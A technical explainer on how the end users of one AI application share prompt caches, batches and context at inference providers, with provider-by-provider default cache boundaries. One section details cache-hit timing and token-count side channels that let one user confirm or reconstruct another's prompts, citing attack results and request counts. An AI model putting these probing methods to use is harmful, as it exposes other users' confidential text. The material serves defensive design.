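# Organization, End-User and Session Boundaries in AI Inference Isolation

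## How the users of one application come to share an inference service

Inference isolation separates requests that run on the same AI service, so that one person's request cannot draw on or reveal what another person's request left behind. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. For large language models this takes expensive hardware, and many companies that build on these models rent it. They send text to a provider, which runs the model and charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word.

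Inference providers isolate their customers from one another. But a customer is often a company with its own application, whose users have no account with the provider. These users may be strangers or rivals, and the separation between them depends largely on how the developer built the application.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells a legal-intake assistant to many law firms. The assistant helps with intake, the first interview with a possible client, in which the firm takes down the facts and checks that it does not already act for the other side. The developer has one account with one provider and uses one 4,000-token system prompt, the standing instructions that open every conversation. The assistant has 1,000 end users, who work at competing firms and sometimes face each other in court.

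### The path of one request

A paralegal at one of the firms signs in and types that a woman wants to sue her former employer, which he names. His browser sends the message to the developer's application server. At this point the server has his login, his firm and the session, meaning this one conversation.

The server then builds the prompt, which contains much more than the paralegal's sentence. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel assistant, in which a line of code joins the system prompt, the user's request, the date and a list of local events into a single string. The intake assistant would similarly join the paralegal's sentence to its own instructions, the earlier turns of the interview and perhaps a record from the firm's files.

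Next the server calls the provider, authenticating with an API key, a secret string that belongs to the developer. OpenAI's *API Overview* says that the key for its GPT models goes in a header of the request. A developer with access to several accounts can add headers that name an organization and a project, and the usage then counts towards those. None of these headers carries the paralegal's login. He can't call the provider directly either, because OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns developers never to put the key in a browser or mobile app, where a malicious user could take it, and to route every request through their own server. This routing protects the key, but it also leaves the end user's identity out of the request. When someone at a rival firm opens the assistant a minute later, the provider receives a second request from the same customer, the developer.

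OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send a safety identifier with their requests. This is a string unique to each user, which the developer hashes (scrambles irreversibly) so that it contains no name or email address. The identifier helps OpenAI trace abuse to one person and makes it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt access for the whole organization, but it does not serve as a login. Other optional fields, which the developer also has to fill in, can affect caching.

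The application server receives the answer, matches it to the open session and passes it to the browser. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, returns headers that identify the organization and workspace in which the request ran, according to its *Workspaces*. Only the developer's records connect that workspace to the paralegal.

### What the provider's machines compute and keep

Before the model writes an answer, it processes the prompt in a stage called prefill. For each token it computes keys and values, which are tensors (arrays of numbers) that the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The machine keeps these tensors in memory as the KV cache because the model needs them to generate every token of the answer. A developer can request prefill alone. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a request with an output limit of zero, for which the model processes the prompt,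 stores the result and returns an empty answer.

A token's keys and values depend on that token and the ones before it, not on later ones. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore need the same keys and values for that opening, and a service can avoid computing them twice by keeping the KV cache after the first request ends. This stored cache is called a prompt cache or prefix cache. OpenAI explains that it contains the key and value tensors, not the text of the prompt. A later request can reuse it only from the first token up to the point where the two prompts differ.

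vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, shows how the lookup works. It cuts each prompt into blocks of B tokens and gives every block a hash, a short fingerprint that also takes in the fingerprint before it:

h₀ = H(first B tokens), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens)

Because of this chain, a match at block j means that everything through block j is identical. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives an example with four-token blocks. A second prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one but reuses only eight of them, because the third block matches only in part. With vLLM's default of sixteen tokens per block, the intake assistant's system prompt would fill 250 blocks.

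The formula does not include who sent the request. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) treats this omission as the root problem with shared caches, because the lookup uses token content and the model-serving software does not have the identity established by authentication. If a request supplies an extra value, called a salt, vLLM includes it in the first block's hash. Without a salt, any request with the same opening can reuse the same blocks.

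A machine seldom works on one prompt at a time. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, describe a typical cluster. A router sends each request to one of several copies of the model, preferring a copy that already caches the request's opening, and the request joins that copy's queue. The copy works through its queue in steps. Each step runs the model once over a batch, made up of pieces of one or more prompts, up to a cap on the total number of tokens. At the cap of 2,048 tokens that Sun and Xiao used in their tests, an uncached 4,000-token system prompt would need at least two steps. All the pieces in a step start and finish together, so a request's own progress depends in part on what else is in the batch. (Providers also sell "batch" processing, in which a customer submits many jobs to run later. That is a different matter.)

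Time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, includes the time for transit and routing, the wait for the steps ahead in the queue, and the duration of the steps that process the prompt. A cache hit shortens the last part. Addagada measured the effect on a single NVIDIA A100 processor with a seven-billion-parameter model, using the server's own counters to exclude network delay. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. The gap widens with the length of the shared text, and it can let one user find out whether another has recently sent the same words.

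Reuse also saves money, which is the main reason a developer might want its users to share a cache. For a recent model with cached tokens billed at a tenth of the normal rate when read, OpenAI calculates that processing the common opening of ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without a cache.

The remaining kind of state is text. A model's context is everything it can refer to while it answers: the system prompt, the messages so far, documents, tool definitions and the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. The context window is the maximum size of the context, up to a million tokens for current Claude models. Prompt caching does not enlarge the window, since cached tokens take up as much room as any others.

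Models don't retain a conversation between requests, so when the paralegal asks a follow-up question, the new prompt has to include the first exchange. In the standard method described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the application resends the full history each time, although a beta feature can keep it on the server for a few minutes. OpenAI also lets an application resend the history, or the application can pass the identifier of an earlier response or a stored conversation, and the service then adds the earlier text. In either case, the application chooses whose words go into the prompt.

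### Isolation boundaries

An isolation boundary is a rule that sorts requests into groups and lets them share a particular kind of state only within their group. The rule can be written as a function g that gives each request a label, so that request A may use state left by request B only if g(A) = g(B). If g returns the organization, all of a customer's requests can share state, while if it returns the session, only the turns of a single conversation can. For the cache, Sun and Xiao call such a group a sharing group, and in their design every request starts in its own group.

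Cache, batch and context each have their own isolation rule, and these rules can differ. The intake assistant, for example, might run with a prompt cache that the whole account shares, batches with no boundary at all, and context that never leaves the session. A vendor who says that its users are isolated therefore tells customers little unless it also specifies which kind of state is isolated.

Sun and Xiao point out that a cache shared within an account but not between accounts assumes that everyone sending requests through the account trusts one another. They argue that an API key should let its holder send requests and charge them to the account, and that neither purpose requires any insight into what others have sent. The assumption may do little harm in a company whose own staff write and read every request, but it is plainly wrong when the users sharing an account are law firms on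 opposite sides of a case.

### The levels at which a boundary can lie

Between the provider and a single conversation there are several places to draw the line.

| Level | What it is | In the intake example | Who can distinguish requests at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that runs the model | The company the developer rents from | The provider |
| Organization | The provider's customer account | The developer's one account | The provider, by the credential |
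| Workspace or project | A subdivision that the account's administrator creates | One, the default | The provider, by the credential or a header |
| Application | The product that calls the model | The intake assistant | The developer; the provider only if the application has its own workspace or key |
| End user | A person or company that uses the application | Each of the 1,000 people | The developer, unless it passes an identifier on |
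| Session | One conversation or agent run | One intake interview | The developer, unless it passes an identifier on |

The levels mostly nest, so a boundary further down the table is stricter and leaves less to reuse. The application doesn't fit neatly into this order, because an organization can run several applications in one workspace or spread one application over several workspaces. The table also has no row for the law firm, the level that matters most to the intake assistant's customers. The developer could treat either each firm or each employee as an end user.

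A provider can use credentials to enforce boundaries between organizations and between workspaces, but it can tell one application's end users apart only by what the developer chooses to send. Providers designed workspaces for a customer's own teams and products rather than its end users. OpenAI gives each project its own keys, rate limits and spending controls. Anthropic suggests separate workspaces for development and production, or for different departments. It allows an organization 100 workspaces by default, so an application with a thousand end users could not give each one a workspace without a special arrangement.

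### What the intake assistant's users share by default

Suppose the developer writes the system prompt, connects the key and changes no other setting.

Where the provider caches prompts automatically, all 1,000 users share a single pool of cached computation, but how much they reuse varies with the service. Anthropic's Messages API caches only when a request enables it, so the users share no prompt cache until the developer turns one on. Even then, the 4,000-token system prompt is too short to be cached by itself on a few older Claude models, which require at least 4,096 tokens. The newest require only 512. OpenAI caches by default, but on its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, the entry that a request writes normally runs to the end of the latest message. If the system prompt and the paralegal's opening message form one such entry, a user at another firm gets a hit only if they begin with exactly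 the same message. For every user to be able to reuse the system prompt, the developer has to mark where it ends. GPT-5.5 places its marks every 2,048 tokens, so one would normally fall inside the system prompt without any action by the developer.

The users' prompts run in the same batched steps whenever they reach the same copy of the model at the same time, and other customers' prompts may run alongside them. The router in Sun and Xiao's cluster chooses a copy based on its load and cached text, and a queue can hold requests from any account.

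The only context the users share is the system prompt, as long as the application puts each person's history only into that person's requests. Stored conversations make this separation easier to get wrong. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and it keeps conversation objects without that time limit. Every firm's interviews are therefore stored together in the developer's one account, and the application's own code has to match each stored conversation to the person who held it.

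## What one end user can learn about another from a shared cache

Suppose two rival firms use the intake assistant within a few minutes of each other, and the developer's account has one prompt cache for all its users. The second firm will not see the first firm's words in an answer. The reused tensors are the same ones that the model would have computed from the second firm's own text. (A response cache, which returns a stored answer to a similar question, is a different mechanism and can show one user's answer to another.)

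The second firm may notice, however, that its answer started sooner than usual. Cache-hit probing means submitting a guessed prompt and watching for a sign like this. It can confirm whether anyone recently sent a prompt that the prober has guessed in full, or reconstruct an unknown prompt a few words at a time. Researchers have confirmed guesses through an application built on a commercial service, but the main published reconstructions ran on servers that the researchers operated themselves.

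### The signals that reach an end user

Any user of an application that streams its answers, showing words as the model produces them, can measure the time to first token, although the application's own work, such as database lookups, adds noise. If the application waits for the complete answer, users can measure only the total time, which depends mostly on the answer's length.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PROMPTPEEK, an attack that uses a variant of this signal against SGLang, an open-source serving program comparable to vLLM. When several requests are waiting, SGLang's cache-aware scheduler first serves the one with the longest cached match. It therefore serves a correct guess before the wrong ones sent with it, so the attacker can use the order of the answers instead of their exact timing.

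Providers also report how many input tokens in each request came from the cache, because those tokens cost less. Unlike response times, this count has no noise. In August 2024, Song, Pang and colleagues measured faster responses to repeated prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and told the company (*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, 2024). By late December the time difference was no longer stable, but the API still reported cache hits.

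The count goes to the application's server, so an end user sees it only if the developer forwards the provider's raw response to the browser or displays token usage. Showing the exact price of each request would reveal the same information. Any of these gives users a reliable signal, even where timing is too noisy to read.

### Conditions for a leak

A guess must match the other prompt from the first token onwards. An outsider would have to reproduce the developer's confidential instructions, but an end user does not, because the application places the same 4,000-token system prompt before everyone's message. The rival's guess therefore begins where the first firm's message began. If the application inserted something specific to each firm before the message, such as a record from that firm's files, the match would end there.

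*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) notes that services typically cache only long prompts, with OpenAI's threshold at 1,024 tokens. That threshold would protect a short message sent by itself, but a 4,000-token system prompt puts even a one-line message over it.

A guess can succeed only while the cached entry still exists. Pennas and colleagues list cache lifetimes of 5 to 60 minutes at OpenAI and up to 30 days on Google's Vertex AI, where the customer sets the duration. vLLM has no time limit and keeps entries until it needs the memory. Memory can run out quickly on a single processor. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the attack recovered nearly complete prompts with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, the recovered text became shorter because new requests pushed the target prompt out of memory.

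The guess must also reach a machine that can use the cached entry. Wu and colleagues ran no tests on a public cloud, where a request may land on a different processor, and they name this as the main difference from their own set-up. Song and colleagues argue that cache-aware routers make it easier to reach a suitable machine. All of the intake assistant's requests have the same opening, so such a router would tend to send them to the same machine.

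### When the timing gap is large enough to see

An end user who can observe only response times can detect a cache hit only if its effect stands out from ordinary variation. Pennas and colleagues timed hits and misses on models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap between hit and miss times widened with the length of the shared text, as in Addagada's test, and with the size of the model. The smallest model showed almost no gap, but the largest ones showed a visible gap even for fairly short shared openings. The gap was narrower on NVIDIA's H100 than on the slower A100 because the H100 completed misses sooner.

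Pennas and colleagues found that the difference in response time between cache hits and misses shrank as the request rate rose, until waiting time far outweighed the time a hit saved and hits looked like misses. Song and colleagues had expected the difference to grow when a server handles many requests at once.

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested this on a vLLM server while real people were using it. Cohen's d, the difference between the average hit and miss times divided by their spread, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two simulated clients began sending requests. Adding more clients made no detectable difference. In a longer experiment, the chance that a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss fell from 65% to 53%, then recovered to 57% under continuous load. Guessing would give 50%. Abu Bakar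 does not regard load as a defense, and an application that is busy at noon may be almost idle at night.

A correct guess at another user's text is easier to detect when that text is long. If everyone already reuses the system prompt, it saves the same time on right and wrong guesses, so only the guessed words affect the difference in response time. Song and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model on an A100 takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process each uncached token. At that rate, a correct guess at a 25-token message saves about 11 milliseconds, which internet delays can easily hide, while a correct guess at a 12,000-token document saves more than five seconds.

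### Confirming a guess

In the experiment most similar to the intake assistant, Song and colleagues built a summarizing application on DeepSeek's commercial API, following the company's guidelines and using one developer key for all users. One user uploaded documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Another user, with no special access, had copies of 200 documents of interest and submitted each once. Using only response times, the second user identified 89% of the documents that the first had uploaded and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest.

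Half of the 200 documents were in the cache, which made any hit more likely to be true. If the first user had uploaded only two of them, the same rates would produce about two true hits and ten false ones, so any single hit would be weak evidence. Repeating the test doesn't immediately resolve the uncertainty, because each probe leaves its own text in the cache and the next probe may hit that text.

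The prober must already have the document and learns only that someone has processed it. Song and colleagues explain that this can still do harm, because it could reveal a law firm's part in a lawsuit or merger before the matter becomes public. The attack requires only that two users share a cache, not that the application has a mistake. In 2024, an audit described in *From Models to Services* (2026) detected cache sharing even between separate customers at 7 of 17 commercial providers.

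Shorter texts can also give a clear result on a quiet server. In a small test for the personal blog post *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, obormot (2026) ran vLLM with a three-billion-parameter model and tried five candidates for a hidden 619-token prompt. One request per candidate was enough to identify the correct one, which took 76 milliseconds, while the others took 133 to 136.

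How often an outsider could guess correctly depends on the material. Pennas and colleagues had a language model try to fill in the personal details in prompts from four public collections. Depending on the collection, the model recovered the details in 23% to 53% of the prompts that contained them, but on the first attempt in only 1.5% to 5%. These figures measure how predictable the text is, on the assumption that the cache always reveals correctly whether a guess is right.

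### Reconstructing a prompt

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ possible messages of n tokens. For V = 100,000 and n = 10, that is 10⁵⁰ messages, so obormot considers it infeasible to recover a prompt from scratch. But if an attacker can use the cache to confirm one token at a time, they need at most n × V guesses, or a million in this case. Using a language model to propose likely next words reduces this to dozens or hundreds of guesses per token.

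Song and colleagues applied this method to the confidential system prompts of a chatbot running on SGLang. Their attacker could send requests that bypassed the chatbot's template, which an ordinary user of the intake assistant cannot do. They report an 89% success rate in recovering tokens, but they recovered only short parts of the prompts, averaging fewer than 12 tokens even among the more successful half of their 200 targets.

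Wu and colleagues went further, also on SGLang, reporting success rates of 95% to 99%, though these include prompts they recovered only in part. The share recovered in full depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. For fill-in-the-blank prompts, it was 31% without background knowledge and 94% when the attacker knew the template and lacked only the user's entries. In one case, 60 requests revealed a person's sex, age, weight and height. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but names and rare words could take thousands. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

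Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, imposed limits that a commercial service might set: five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a fixed amount of cache memory. Their target was a medical consultation form on vLLM, and the attacker knew its template and had learned from public conversations between patients and doctors which entries tend to go together. The attack often found the disease but seldom the complete form. Without the limits, the best method recovered 49% of complete forms, at an average of half a million attempts each. (Their frequently cited results on legal questions concern a response cache.)

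Specialized applications may be more exposed than general ones. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the guessing model on text from the victim's field and tested it on SGLang. For financial questions, this cut the average from 241 requests per token to 19. However, a model trained on finance needed 24% to 54% more requests for medical questions than an untrained one. The researchers did not test legal text, but an attacker who uses a legal-intake assistant would know to train the model on legal text.

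| Reconstruction experiment | Engine, all self-hosted | What the attacker had | Success | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | SGLang | Requests outside the template; similar public prompts | At most 81 tokens from one prompt | 111 per recovered token |
| Wu and colleagues, nothing known | SGLang | Ordinary API access | 31% to 90% of prompts in full | 126 to 212 per token |
| Wu and colleagues, template known | SGLang | Ordinary API access and the template | 94% or more of entries in full | 50 to 132 per token |
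| Zheng and colleagues, with limits | vLLM | The form's template; public medical conversations | 62% of disease entries; with another method, 12.5% of whole forms | About 2,250 and 1,090 attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | SGLang | Text from the same field | 31% to 90% within 1,000 requests | 19 to 209 per token |

A real attack would take more requests than Wu and colleagues report, because their counts leave out the filler requests that their method also sends and come from a server with only one other user.

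### How the unit of reuse changes the odds

SGLang can match prompts token by token, which suits reconstruction well. With vLLM's 16-token blocks, a guess earns nothing until all 16 tokens are right. If the unit is u tokens long, the upper limit on the number of guesses becomes:

(n / u) × Vᵘ

A good guessing model reduces V but not the exponent. If the right token is always among the model's ten best proposals, recovering sixteen tokens takes at most 160 guesses one token at a time, but up to 10¹⁶ when all sixteen must be guessed together. In simulations by Song and colleagues, increasing the block size from one token to four lowered the recovery rate from 91.5% to 49% and more than doubled the requests per token.

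Blocks protect forms much less than they protect free prose, because each entry in a form may have only a limited set of likely values. Zheng and colleagues succeeded against 16-token blocks by trying complete entries from such a set and moving on to the next entry after a hit.

When a cache entry ends with the latest message, as it normally does on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, a rival has to match the whole first message at once. A guess that gets 24 of 25 tokens right looks the same as one that gets none, so the rival can confirm a complete guess but can't reconstruct the message piece by piece. Later messages are even harder to confirm, because the prompt then includes the model's earlier answer, which would also have to match word for word. GPT-5.5 has a mark every 2,048 tokens, so its second mark would fall at token 4,096, and a rival would have to match the first 96 tokens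 of the intake message to reach it.

However, coarse reuse can make a correct guess easier to detect. If the developer of the intake assistant has not marked the end of the system prompt, a wrong guess at the first message reuses nothing, while a correct one reuses both the system prompt and the message, more than 4,000 tokens in all. At 0.45 milliseconds per token, the difference is about 1.8 seconds. If the end of the system prompt is marked, the difference shrinks to the few milliseconds needed to process the message. Marking it saves the developer money and also weakens the timing signal, but it does not weaken the signal from the reported token count.

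### Two prompts in the intake assistant

Suppose the assistant has a form for conflict checks, and one firm's entries produce the message "Check for conflicts: client Dana Reyes, opposing party Norvale Freight." Norvale's own lawyers use the same assistant and know the form's wording. They also know that the company dismissed six people last month, so they can test every name with six guesses. A hit would suggest that Reyes is looking for a lawyer, but it would not show which firm had sent the message, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their own attack. The risk is greater if Reyes's firm uploads Norvale's staff handbook for a summary, because Norvale has an identical copy and, for a long document, the difference in response time between a hit and a miss is large enough to measure with a stopwatch.

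The second prompt is the paralegal's account of the interview: "She says her supervisor started cutting her shifts in March, two weeks after she asked about unpaid overtime, and that a coworker heard him joke about it." Nobody at Norvale could write this sentence in advance, so confirmation fails. Reconstruction would require that the engine reuse small units of text, not just whole messages, and that the entry stay in the cache long enough. Even at the rates Wu and colleagues achieved with a known template, 40 tokens would take between 2,000 and 5,300 guesses, all sent through the assistant's own interface.

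A developer can apply the same test to any application by asking whether one user could write a short list of what another is likely to send. For an assistant that helps people write poems, the list would be far too long, and a hit would reveal little. For the intake assistant, a cache shared by all firms is a real risk, even if nobody ever reconstructs a sentence from it, because law firms on opposite sides of a dispute know the same names and often hold the same documents.

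## Finding the boundary the provider enforces

Norvale's lawyers can test names against another firm's conflict checks only if the provider lets the two firms' requests share a cache. Every provider has a default rule for which requests share one, and most limit sharing to a customer's account or a subdivision of it. The intake assistant's users therefore all share one cache unless the developer has split them across several accounts or subdivisions.

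### Reading the documentation

Providers tend to state the rule in one sentence, often far from their main explanation of caching. OpenAI puts it in the FAQ at the end of its caching guide. Fireworks, which hosts AI models for developers, puts it under data privacy, and Google in a document about data retention. Searching for "share", "isolate" and "scope" is quicker than reading each guide in full.

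The unit named in the sentence can be misread. When DeepSeek (2024) introduced the cache for its API, it promised that each user's cache was "isolated and logically invisible to others". "User" here means the holder of the API account, though someone building the intake assistant might take it to mean the paralegal. In Song and colleagues' experiment on DeepSeek's API, two users of one application shared a cache because both went through the developer's key. *Context Caching*, DeepSeek's technical guide, gives no boundary. It explains that when the system detects the same opening in several requests, it saves that opening for later ones. Requests from two paralegals at different firms would therefore be enough to make the assistant's system prompt reusable for everyone on the account.

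Other providers state only an outer limit on cache sharing. OpenAI does not share caches across organizations or across the regions where it processes requests. Within those limits, any two requests with the same opening may share a cache. OpenAI says it chooses a machine for each request within an organization and region based on the current load, a hash of the opening tokens and an optional key from the developer. It does not list the project as a factor, so a developer should not expect two OpenAI projects to have separate caches.

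Users can also miss each other's cache entries by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes file paths in its system prompt and the working directory at the start of each conversation, so two sessions in different directories never begin with the same text. Anthropic describes Claude Code's cache as "effectively scoped to one machine and directory" but adds that the underlying API cache is broader. At OpenAI, load can also cause misses, because cached entries stay on individual machines and traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to other machines. A developer who sees few hits between users may wrongly conclude that the provider isolates them, when lighter traffic or a small change to the prompt would bring the hits back.

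Some services have more than one cache, and a promise about one may not cover the others. Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, has two retention policies. In-memory retention removes entries within an hour of their last use. Extended retention keeps them for up to 24 hours by moving the tensors to storage attached to the processor. Microsoft says that it does not share caches between Azure subscriptions, the units in which customers group and pay for their Azure resources, but it says this only when describing in-memory retention. Models newer than GPT-5.4 support only extended retention. The subscription boundary probably applies to extended retention too, but a developer whose contracts depend on it should ask Microsoft to confirm.

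Google avoids this ambiguity for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes one cache in memory and another in durable storage, which takes over when memory is full. For both caches, Google promises to scope the data to the customer's project and never serve it to another project.

W&B Inference, a model-hosting service from Weights & Biases, has the widest default boundary. Requests with identical openings may reuse cached work "on shared infrastructure when the backend allows it". This wording does not limit reuse to one customer's account, so a developer should assume that other customers' users may share the cache until the application sends a value that narrows the boundary. The 2024 audit of commercial providers found that cached work is sometimes shared between customers.

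### The defaults in December 2026

By default, Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account on its serverless service, where customers share machines. On a dedicated deployment, which runs for one customer, all requests share a single cache by default.

Anthropic's cache boundary depends on where the customer buys the model. According to its *Prompt caching*, every platform isolates caches between organizations. Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry also isolate them between workspaces, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service do not.

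The table gives the defaults in the providers' documentation as of December 5, 2026. Two of the statements are older. DeepSeek's promise dates from August 2024, and Google's statement about Claude comes from a version of its documentation that lists no model later than Claude 4.5, which places it in late 2025.

| Service | Default cache boundary | Are two end users of one application inside it? |
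|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's own API | Workspace | Yes, if the application uses one workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Workspace | Yes, if the application uses one workspace |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Workspace | Yes, if the application uses one workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Organization | Yes |
| Claude run by Google Cloud | Organization (Anthropic) or project (Google) | Yes, if the application uses one project |
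| OpenAI | Organization and processing region | Yes, if the same region processes their requests |
| Azure OpenAI | Subscription | Yes, if the application uses one subscription |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Project | Yes, if the application uses one project |
| DeepSeek | Account | Yes |
| Fireworks, serverless | Account | Yes |
| Fireworks, dedicated | The whole deployment | Yes |
| W&B Inference | None stated | Yes, possibly with other customers' users |

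No service in the table separates two end users unless the developer does something to distinguish them.

These defaults can change. Anthropic (2024) introduced workspaces in September 2024, but all the workspaces in an organization shared one cache until February 5, 2026, when the boundary moved to the workspace. Anthropic announced that date in *Prompt caching*, but its *Release notes* entry for the day covers only a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and controls over where inference runs. A developer who gave each law firm its own workspace in 2025 had separate keys and budgets for the firms but one cache for all of them, and could easily have missed the change. A security questionnaire that describes a provider's boundary should also say when someone last checked it.

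### The same Claude model on different clouds

Developers can reach the same Claude model through several services, and the company that bills them is not always the one that runs it. AWS sells Claude through two services. AWS operates the inference stack for Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, with AWS providing login, access control and billing. Claude Platform on AWS opened on May 11, 2026, so older advice about "Claude on AWS" normally refers to Bedrock.

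Anthropic explains that the cache is in whichever infrastructure serves the model. The boundary mostly depends on who runs that infrastructure. It is the workspace when Anthropic does, and Anthropic says it is the organization when AWS or Google does.

Microsoft Foundry only partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Anthropic's infrastructure and one on Azure's. Customers choose one when they configure a deployment. Anthropic names the workspace as the boundary for Foundry, but customers there manage Claude through Foundry resources and deployments. Before relying on the boundary to separate law firms, the developer needs to ask whether the resource or the deployment counts as a workspace, and whether the answer is the same for both hosting options.

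Google Cloud also has two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. A customer quoted there describes the Anthropic-managed version as the native Claude API with Google Cloud as the access layer. That suggests this version enforces the workspace boundary, though a developer should get this confirmed too.

Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of the version that Google manages. Google Cloud states that caches are unique to a customer's project and that other projects cannot use them. This boundary is narrower than the organization boundary Anthropic gives, because a Google Cloud organization can hold many projects. But Google also states in the same document that its Claude service behaves as Anthropic's documentation describes, which suggests that the boundary is the organization.

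The boundary could be the project or the organization. Google runs the servers and should know how it divides their memory, and its promise for Gemini also applies at the project level. Anthropic may be using "organization" loosely, to mean whatever unit a cloud treats as a customer. But Google's statement is about a year old, and Anthropic's is more recent.

For most applications the conflict makes no difference. If the intake assistant runs in one Google Cloud project, its users share a cache under either statement. The conflict matters only if the developer gives each firm its own project to separate their caches. The developer should then assume the wider boundary until Google confirms the narrower one or a test shows it. Wrongly assuming the narrower boundary would leave the firms exposed to each other, whereas the opposite mistake would only create some unnecessary work.

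Some applications switch clouds when one is overloaded, and a gateway that forwards requests to providers may do this for them. Users of such an application are only as separate from each other as the widest boundary among the services handling their requests allows.

### Access isolation on Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock lets a customer divide its account into projects, which look much like Anthropic's workspaces. AWS's *Projects and workspaces on the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a project as a logical boundary that isolates workloads. The bedrock-mantle endpoint is one of the addresses to which applications send requests, though AWS recommends a different one, bedrock-runtime, for new applications. On bedrock-mantle, a project and a workspace are the same thing, called a project in requests that use OpenAI's format and a workspace in requests that use Anthropic's.

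AWS lists the benefits as access isolation, cost monitoring and observability (usage figures for each project). Administrators isolate access by writing policies in IAM, AWS's permission system, about who may use which project. AWS does not mention the prompt cache in this description.

Access isolation and cache isolation protect against different things. An access policy can stop an employee in the developer's marketing department from using the intake assistant's project, but it can't stop a lawyer at a rival firm from typing a guess into the assistant. The lawyer needs no AWS login, because the developer's server sends the guess to AWS with full permission. Whether the guess hits depends on what the cache lookup includes, which an access policy does not change. Since Anthropic describes the cache for Claude on Bedrock as organization-wide, a developer should assume that projects in the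 same account share it.

This is easy to get wrong because the providers use the same name for different things. Anthropic's own API and Bedrock's endpoint both accept a header named "anthropic-workspace-id". On Anthropic's API it can select a workspace with its own cache, while on Bedrock it takes the identifier of a Bedrock project. Suppose the developer has given every firm a workspace on Anthropic's API, then moves to Bedrock, creates a project for each firm, and puts the new identifiers in the same header. Every request succeeds, and every firm's usage appears on its own line. According to Anthropic's description, however, all the firms share one cache again. Neither the responses nor the usage reports would show an error.

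Claude Platform on AWS also uses IAM, but there both kinds of isolation follow the same boundary, the workspace. Every inference request must name a workspace, and AWS explains that the workspace is also the main object that IAM policies protect. An example in AWS's *IAM policies*, titled "per-customer workspace isolation", restricts a role, an identity that a program can assume, to a single workspace. Anthropic already divides the cache by workspace, and the policy guards against a mistake in the developer's code. If the server handles each firm's requests under that firm's own role, AWS refuses any request that a bug has labelled with another firm's workspace identifier. Without the policy, that request would put one firm's text in another firm's cache.

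### Sharing inside a dedicated deployment

Law firms often ask vendors whether their data is processed on shared machines. The developer of the intake assistant might respond by renting a dedicated deployment. The developer could then truthfully say that no other customer of the provider uses it, but the deployment would not separate the law firms from one another.

Under Fireworks' defaults, moving from the serverless service to a dedicated deployment doesn't change who shares the assistant's cache. The serverless service already keeps other accounts out, and the dedicated deployment has one cache for all its requests, so in both cases the 1,000 users share a cache only with one another.

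The move may make probing easier. Fireworks caches only within one replica (one running copy of the model). A small deployment may have a single replica, in which case every guess reaches the machine that holds the other firm's entry. Entries usually last at least several minutes, and sometimes several hours. Other customers' traffic no longer competes for memory or adds noise to the response times. For dedicated deployments, Fireworks also reports the number of cached tokens in the response headers, so the application server must not pass those headers on to the browser.

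Fireworks acknowledges this, but argues that a shared cache preserves privacy even in an application with many customers because caching does not change the model's output. It calls the remaining risk of a timing attack minor. That is fair for many applications, but it understates the risk for the intake assistant, where opposing firms may hold the same long documents. Developers who want full isolation can send an extra value with each request, which prevents requests with different values from sharing cached data.

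A developer who runs an open-source engine such as vLLM on their own servers is in the same position. Unless requests carry a salt, the boundary is the server, and everyone the developer gives access to is inside it.

### One workspace or project per customer

If a provider isolates each subdivision of an account, the developer can create one for each business customer. The provider then enforces the separation, so the developer does not depend on an optional field in every request.

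This works only where each subdivision has a separate cache. Caches are separated by workspace on Anthropic's own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, and by project for Gemini on Google Cloud. OpenAI does not promise this separation for its projects, nor does AWS for Bedrock projects. On Azure OpenAI, the developer would need a separate subscription for each firm, since Microsoft offers no way to turn prompt caching off. Google lets an administrator turn Gemini caching off for one project and leave it on for the others, which would suit a single firm with unusually strict requirements.

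Providers also limit the number of subdivisions. Anthropic allows an organization 1,000 workspaces by default, not counting the default workspace or archived ones, and raises the limit on request. An older version of its documentation listed the limit as 100, and that figure still appears in advice to developers. AWS allows 1,000 Bedrock projects per account, but it recommends one per application and does not present them as a way to separate customers.

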